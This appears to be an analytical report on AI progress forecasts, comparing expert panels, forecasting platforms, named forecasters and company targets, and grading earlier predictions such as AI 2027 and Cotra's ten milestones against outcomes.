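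The agreement on November has a similar weakness. Most of those methods rely on Anthropic's index scores, its staff's reports or METR's reading of the company's private records, so one error in Anthropic's data could move several dates at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who was herself alarmed by the evidence, told readers the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Running comparable records from OpenAI or Google through the same model would be a much better test than applying a seventh method to Anthropic, provided that whoever ran it hadn't seen the Anthropic dates.

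## What expert panels, forecasting platforms and individuals expect

Even the AI Futures Model relies on human judgement for inputs such as the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Many forecasters give a probability or a date directly, without a formal model. Their answers are hard to compare because few address the same question and many predate METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic.

### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

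The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public among the respondents. About 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, also take part. The institute usually reports each group's median answer, which stops a few extreme answers from moving the result but hides disagreement. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. It adds that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

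The wording of a panel question can change what the answer means. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the institute's claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Experts had estimated what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The objection seems right, so the figure is best left out of comparisons of probabilities. Answers can be hard to interpret even with a careful definition. For a pilot study with the institute, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth rate of effective compute, but some participants' written reasons suggested that they had something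 else in mind.

Anyone can make predictions on forecasting platforms, which score them once the outcome is known. Metaculus awards points and sometimes small prizes, and people on Manifold bet with play money. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

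Questions on forecasting platforms can be very narrow. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* covers only an Anthropic model on the scale of Claude Opus 4. Fixing the scale removes the benefit of bigger training runs, so the forecast date should be later than it would be for the best model of any size.

AI Digest runs a yearly survey with help from the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists optional questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey is partly meant to test a particular view, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says it helps track something like the *AI 2027* worldview. People who already take that view seriously are probably more likely to fill in the survey.

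Named individuals usually risk only their reputations on a forecast, and many have a stake in AI. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Ajeya Cotra works at METR. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, advises the US government's AI testing centre and runs a safety research group. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered Cotra a bet of up to $10,000 against short timelines, which is a much firmer commitment than most forecasters make.

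### Coding forecasts

LEAP's newest coding forecasts, from April and May 2026, concern METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expects a model to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. For the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, the survey's median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

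The experts' two answers imply a sudden slowdown. To go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December, horizons would have to double about every seven months, METR's original long-run pace. They would then double only every 39 months to reach eight hours by the end of 2030, far slower than any trend METR has measured. The two medians may come from different people, and some panel members may have doubted that METR would still be measuring horizons by then. Even so, it is hard to see what evidence would support such an abrupt change.

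These forecasts also became outdated quickly. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, somewhat less than the four hours Naam uses. Either figure is a fifth to a quarter of the model's 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 50% horizon of a working week that METR reported in November corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly eight to ten hours, so models may already have passed the experts' 2030 milestone.

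Manifold's traders expected much faster growth than the experts did. Their market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies a question from the AI Digest survey. Early in 2026, traders put an 18% chance on a doubling time under three months and 5% on one over seven. Their median was about 3.9 months, close to the 3.6 that METR reported in November. At that median pace, a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 400 hours in December 2027, compared with about 50 at the experts' implied pace.

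In January, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She explains that extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat under 20 hours, and that she chose a higher figure in case the recent pace was faster. She soon thought her forecast was too low, and by May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), she considered 100 hours plausible.

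In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades for the same date, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is compatible with Cotra's 24 hours because the two forecasts describe different kinds of task. For 90% reliability, Greenblatt expected hours or days. On easily checked tasks, a model can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt tried this approach on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. Redwood Research reports that the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, with low code quality.

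### Cyber forecasts

LEAP's cyber forecasts estimate damage and provide little direct evidence of what models can do. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how much money people would report losing to cybercrime under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers, measured as losses reported to the FBI.

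| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. At the same growth rate, they would reach about $43 billion in 2028. The median expert therefore expects rapid AI progress to raise losses only about 17% above this trend, and slow progress to leave them below it. Many panel members expected deepfakes and personalised scams to cause much of the damage. A model that breaks into hardened software more often may hardly affect these losses, so the forecasts don't contradict the fast improvement in AISI's test results.

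The panel also gave a 62% chance (the expert median) that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, they gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 15%. They most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the causes.

### Forecasts of automated research

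In May, Clark put the chance that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. He thinks most AI research is routine engineering, such as scaling up systems and finding bugs, and that models are already good at it. He cites an Anthropic test in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. He concedes that AI has not yet produced an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

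Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice his previous figure. He gave models a hard research problem that people had already worked on extensively, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. Their main weaknesses were a shortage of good ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue. He thought that, at the current rate, models were at least several years from matching top experts at getting results from expensive experiments. He also thought this might delay full automation, but that models that do engineering work very fast could still speed up research a lot, even with mediocre judgment about what to try.

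In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance to AI outperforming the best human experts in every field. By August, models were reaching the smaller milestones on her list 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the larger ones. She notes on Planned Obsolescence that she chose the smaller tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

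Christiano has become more worried this autumn. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds, and that he had low confidence in the data. He cited AI's recent advances in mathematics and a test using freelance jobs that take about ten hours. Models did under 2% of those jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% now. In an interview covered in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. He expects progress to slow eventually, but BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him saying there is "really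 no evidence" that it will in the next four years.

LEAP's experts, at the other extreme, gave an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under the survey's definition, AGI must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, the experts' median date for that agreement is 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, their medians imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and an overall median in the late 2050s.

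The writer Scott Alexander uses a definition that is easier to meet, which is AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave this a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly extends METR's trend, but allows for an earlier date if AI speeds up its own development and a later one if a computing shortage around 2028 slows it. Other forecasts are too vague to compare. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, published in October, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with LEAP's wording and asks how anyone could score it a year from now.

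### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In autumn 2025 it set an earlier goal, an AI research intern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and the company says it met that goal on schedule. That is some evidence that OpenAI sets realistic dates, but the company defined the goal and judged the result itself. Automated research is a public milestone for every frontier laboratory, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*.

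A target shows what a company is spending money to achieve but gives no probability of success. It can help bring the event about, and can attract investors and staff whether or not the company meets it. Company leaders' predictions have some of the same problems. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest (Observer, *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026). However, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found company leaders only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

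### Why the forecasts differ

The table puts the forecasts for research and general ability together, starting with the narrower milestones.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | Leading company could lose all technical staff and under 25% of its pace | 10% by end of 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
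| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI trains a stronger successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
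| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 80% by 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nothing slows progress |

Clark's probability for the end of 2028 is about twice Greenblatt's, but their milestones may differ. An AI that could train a better successor unaided, but more slowly than a company full of people, would be closer to what Cotra calls adequacy than to what she calls parity. Clark's probability doubles between 2027 and the end of 2028, so if Greenblatt's milestone comes about a year after Clark's, Clark's figures imply roughly a 30% chance of reaching Greenblatt's milestone by the end of 2028. That is almost exactly Greenblatt's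 estimate, though the match could be a coincidence, and the two still disagree about how much taste matters.

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the LEAP panel's forecasts and those of the individuals. METR's time horizon is a precise measure, and the median LEAP expert still expected its growth to slow drastically. The panel draws on many fields, and its members probably follow AI benchmarks less closely than Greenblatt or Cotra do. People who publish their own timelines tend to find the subject urgent. An average of the two groups' forecasts would depend mostly on how many people from each group were included.

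Greenblatt's figure predates METR's report, which found a bigger speed-up than he had expected this year, so he might well give a higher probability now. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks the forecasters who brought their dates forward after the report moved in the right direction, though he worries that some are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have moved months earlier, given what the companies were already saying. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

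Sceptics give less weight to benchmarks and more to bottlenecks. Naam relies on records of real work, which can also be extrapolated. In October, agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. If that length keeps doubling only every 19 months, as a rough fit to OpenAI's success rates suggests, it will reach about 40 minutes in December 2028. If it doubles every five months, as the length of tasks with a 50% success rate did, it will reach nearly ten hours. Full automation by then would be very hard to believe if the length were 40 minutes, but possible if it were nearly ten hours. Tadepalli, who doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, worries more about the supply of computing power for experiments.

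### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human teams on Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is essentially no evidence that either side was better (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Choosing good bots still matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

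In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the best systems use several companies' models to investigate parts of a question, gather data and debate the answer. Developers can also give a bot only old data, have it predict events that have since happened, and adjust its instructions. The human entrants shared just $5,000 in prize money, so the contest may not have drawn their full effort.

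Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the main advantage of AI models in forecasting is speed. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. The model can therefore look up the history of similar events where a person would have to rely on judgement.

That advantage is less useful for questions about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026. Some experts he consulted think the misses share a cause and amount to one large error that may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things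 happened before works badly in a field that changes this fast. If they are right, a bot that forecasts as well as the best humans will make the same mistakes about AI.

Alexander also asked the Forecasting Research Institute's experts whether telling a bot to assume fast timelines would help. They said the bot just gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies. About a year ago, bots did much worse on conditional questions, such as what happens if nobody slows AI development, and many of the forecasts in the table have that form. Nobody has had time to test bots on forecasts several years ahead. A bot's estimate of next month's best index score is worth having because people can soon check many forecasts like it. Its forecast of when research will be automated deserves much less trust, and agreement with LEAP's experts would be weak confirmation,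 since the bot's inputs probably include the same arguments the experts have read.

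## How earlier forecasts have fared

Enough AI forecasts have now passed their target dates to compare them with what happened. Forecasters expected some developments too late and others too early, so moving every date earlier would not correct their mistakes.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score needs a date and a rule for deciding what happened. For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score:

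Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which have been settled. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as early as it did, in July 2025. That forecast scores 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84.

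One bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. A better test is calibration, which means that if a forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them should happen. Calibration is hard to test on AI forecasts because it takes many questions that are largely independent, and the answers to AI questions usually depend on the same thing.

The tournament had three other AI questions, on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and reading comprehension. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in language models could have caused all four, and if they tended to happen together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The superforecasters probably made something closer to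 a single mistake, which was to underestimate how fast language models would improve.

A scenario predicts progress over time, so scorers can use a pace ratio, the progress made by some date divided by the progress predicted. This ratio can make a forecast look much less accurate than the raw scores do. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, only about 10 points short, but the 2.5-point gain was about a fifth of the 13 points predicted.

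### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories. A simple average over the 15 predictions is higher, at 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on uplift, the speed-up from using AI, fell short mainly because the project's starting estimate was too high. The project explains that it wrote the scenario before METR published its trial showing a slowdown.

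By August 2026 the authors put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the forecast pace. They thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The next chapter did worse. It describes China's government bringing the country's AI projects together and prioritizing computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. They had also expected better security at the leading company. Their biggest numerical error was on AI's salience to the public, because the survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern, though they now wonder whether it was the right survey.

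Authors who grade their own forecasts can be too lenient, and they decide which predictions count. In August they dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark ones, which had gone badly. Some of the rise from 65% may come from that change. Still, they don't seem to have graded especially generously. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found reality only about a month behind the scenario. A one-month lag over six months is a pace of about 83%, well above the authors' own figure for the year.

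Kokotajlo uses the ratio to estimate when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace gives mid-2027, and 60% gives early 2028. These dates imply that the scenario itself reaches the milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 20 months by the full range of 70% to 90% gives dates between February and August 2027.

That calculation assumes that actual progress will match the scenario equally well when the scenario speeds up, but time horizons suggest it won't. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% horizon was on pace with a central path from the scenario's model (a ratio of 1.04), but that path climbs to about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If November's 50% horizon of a working week corresponds to 8 to 10 hours at 80%, the actual 80% horizon is nearly four doublings short of that path, or more than a year behind at the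 current pace.

Uplift, by contrast, appears to be ahead of the scenario, which has AI making research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The authors infer from METR's report that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, which by Redwood Research's formula requires research to go about twice as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz also reads METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario. An average pace therefore hides large differences between measures, and none of them yet tests the scenario's most distinctive claim, that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within about a year.

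### Medians that moved out and back

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI, by which they mean roughly TED-AI. The table's last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
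| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

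Forecasters can revise often and still use evidence well, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should make it now. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that they reacted too little to the evidence each time. Lifland's dates moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. At the start, he had discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

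A forecast that moves later and then back again suggests the opposite fault, overreaction to new evidence. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than Automated Coder, was 2030. Sixteen months and several revisions later, his median for Automated Coder was January 2030, so someone who had ignored the revisions in between would have ended up with almost the same forecast.

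Forecasts lengthened in 2025 partly for reasons other than AI progress. Lifland cites corrections to the forecasting model, METR's slowdown result and early output from a new model. He probably gave the slowdown result too much weight, because it concerned tools that were soon out of date. The shortening in April 2026 had better support. METR's trend had stayed fast, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. But Kokotajlo's forecast shortened partly because he lowered the time horizon he required.

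The swings are also small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters admitted. Lifland's 80% range for when coding would be automated ran from mid-2027 to 2085, while his median moved by less than two years. The forecasters seem to have updated reasonably, with some overreaction to the latest few months, and changes in their medians get more attention than they deserve.

### Cotra's ten predictions

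In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra named two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She scored these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence on 13 August.

| Field | Task at 80% | Task at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
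| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent game, ten hours long if text-based: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

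Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was far ahead, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year, and by a lenient reading AI had managed four after about 60% of the forecast period. If successes arrive at a steady rate, that is 1.3 times the expected pace, which is similar to her impression.

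Ten predictions are too few to establish much more. Even if the tasks were independent, chance would typically move the final count by one or two, so a count of four to six would fit Cotra's probabilities well. Several verdicts are also debatable. Cotra used two AI models for much of the scoring, and they gave different verdicts on whether an AI had already organised a birthday party. Some readers also doubted that AI could explain its mathematics well enough to write the paper.

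Her January forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon was off in the same direction. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed roughly a working week, which is about what METR reported in November.

### Mathematics

Events since August have made mathematics the area where earlier forecasts were most clearly wrong. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Cotra's harder mathematics task, producing a paper good enough for a top journal, now looks modest by comparison.

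LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made by 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. The proof came about 14 months after the survey.

These probabilities are less damning than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, at least two years after publication. Recognition took seven years for the one earlier solution. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and forecasters who thought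 AI was nowhere near a solution will get excellent scores. If recognition again takes seven years, they will do well on the 2030 question too.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed publication and an AI working independently, so Alpöge's part in the proof may keep the question open. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. This summer, top forecasters gave a 5% chance to an AI solution during 2026, which is a clearer miss because they were looking only a few months ahead.

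The experts' written reasons help explain the error. Those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the rest needed deep new concepts. Both reasons concern how hard the problems are for people. Mayland had warned himself in advance that problems he found extremely hard might be easier for a system with enormous computing power. Those with high forecasts stressed that mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because software can verify it.

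### Panels and surveys

The AI Digest survey for 2025 tested forecasters who follow the field closely. Most of the 421 respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table uses Epoch AI's results, and its last column shows the actual gain divided by the median forecast gain.

| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
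| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
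| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

The mathematics forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath. On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks others failed to extend the existing trend. The revenue forecast missed partly because it started from an out-of-date figure, and partly because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had assumed two- or threefold growth.

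People with short timelines predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people with longer ones. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean for the automation of research, so a good record of predicting scores doesn't show that a forecaster is right about automation. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks.

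That tournament also gives some support to extrapolating trends. Across all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. Group medians were much more accurate than individuals but did no better than the rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule, so the result may not hold if AI progress changes speed.

Forecasting panels have been revising their forecasts in the direction that would have corrected their past errors. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters had also been further off than experts in 2022.

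### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Sceptics rarely attach probabilities to their claims, which makes the claims hard to score. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That forecast is still unresolved. Treating it as 95% confident would give him a Brier score of 0.0025 if he is right and 0.90 if he is wrong. He also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's stated view that month was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, which implies a probability closer to 50%, and by April his median had returned to 2029.

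In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on the Millennium problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within 17 months.

Ryan Greenblatt, who is no sceptic, expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.7, so the gain from AI was two to five times what he expected. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But Greenblatt's forecast is less clearly wrong than the one about the Riemann hypothesis, because METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2x, which is inside Greenblatt's range.

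Greenblatt seems to have done better in judging a bolder claim, Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave it about a 6% chance. With only weeks left, that low estimate looks right.

Famous predictions by enthusiasts have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success, the Olympiad gold medal, among five settled forecasts. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site collects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its sample leans towards the most extreme ones. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges company leaders more favourably, finding that what they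 promised in six months mostly arrived in six to 18. He also found his own forecasts from March 2025 too slow.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This record is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made, since it would be poor for safe predictions and very good for long shots.

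### Where forecasters were too slow and where too fast

Forecasters have underestimated AI most on hard problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and security competitions. Coding also fits this description, but forecasters' record on it is mixed, perhaps because they already expected a lot. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, an error Epoch AI found hard to explain, while Cotra underestimated growth in time horizons.

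Forecasters have tended to expect governments, public opinion and the physical world to change faster than they do, as with China's consolidation and the rise in public concern over the past two years. Kokotajlo made similar errors in a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came, although AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years before he expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the race to superintelligence claimed that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this as wrong, with Chinese models three to six months behind. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected far too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to AI.

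Revenue doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it depends on adoption but grew much faster than the survey respondents expected. A likely reason is that a company can buy a coding tool without waiting for a government, a factory or the public. In the scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essays, however, revenue is well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that he sketched, so forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated it.

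Automated research falls between these groups. Software can check much of the engineering, but choosing what to study is closer to Cotra's example of organising a wedding, which needs judgement and reliability over a long project. The record is consistent with speeding up the forecasts for engineering by 30% to 50%, but it gives no such reason to speed up the forecasts for judgement.

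## How much one new model release should change a forecast

Companies now release frontier models every few weeks, and people often revise their forecasts after a single release. A release should change a forecast only to the extent that the model's score differs from the score expected for that date on the existing trend, relative to the noise in the scores. A new record alone is not surprising, because regular records are expected when the trend is rising.

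Epoch AI publishes weekly values for its 14-point-a-year trend line, so anyone can check a release against it.

| Model | Released | Score | Compared with the trend for that date | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 0.1 above | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 0.9 below | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 2.2 below | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 0.3 above | Yes |
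| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 3.9 below | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 1.6 above | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.5 above | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 2.1 below | No |

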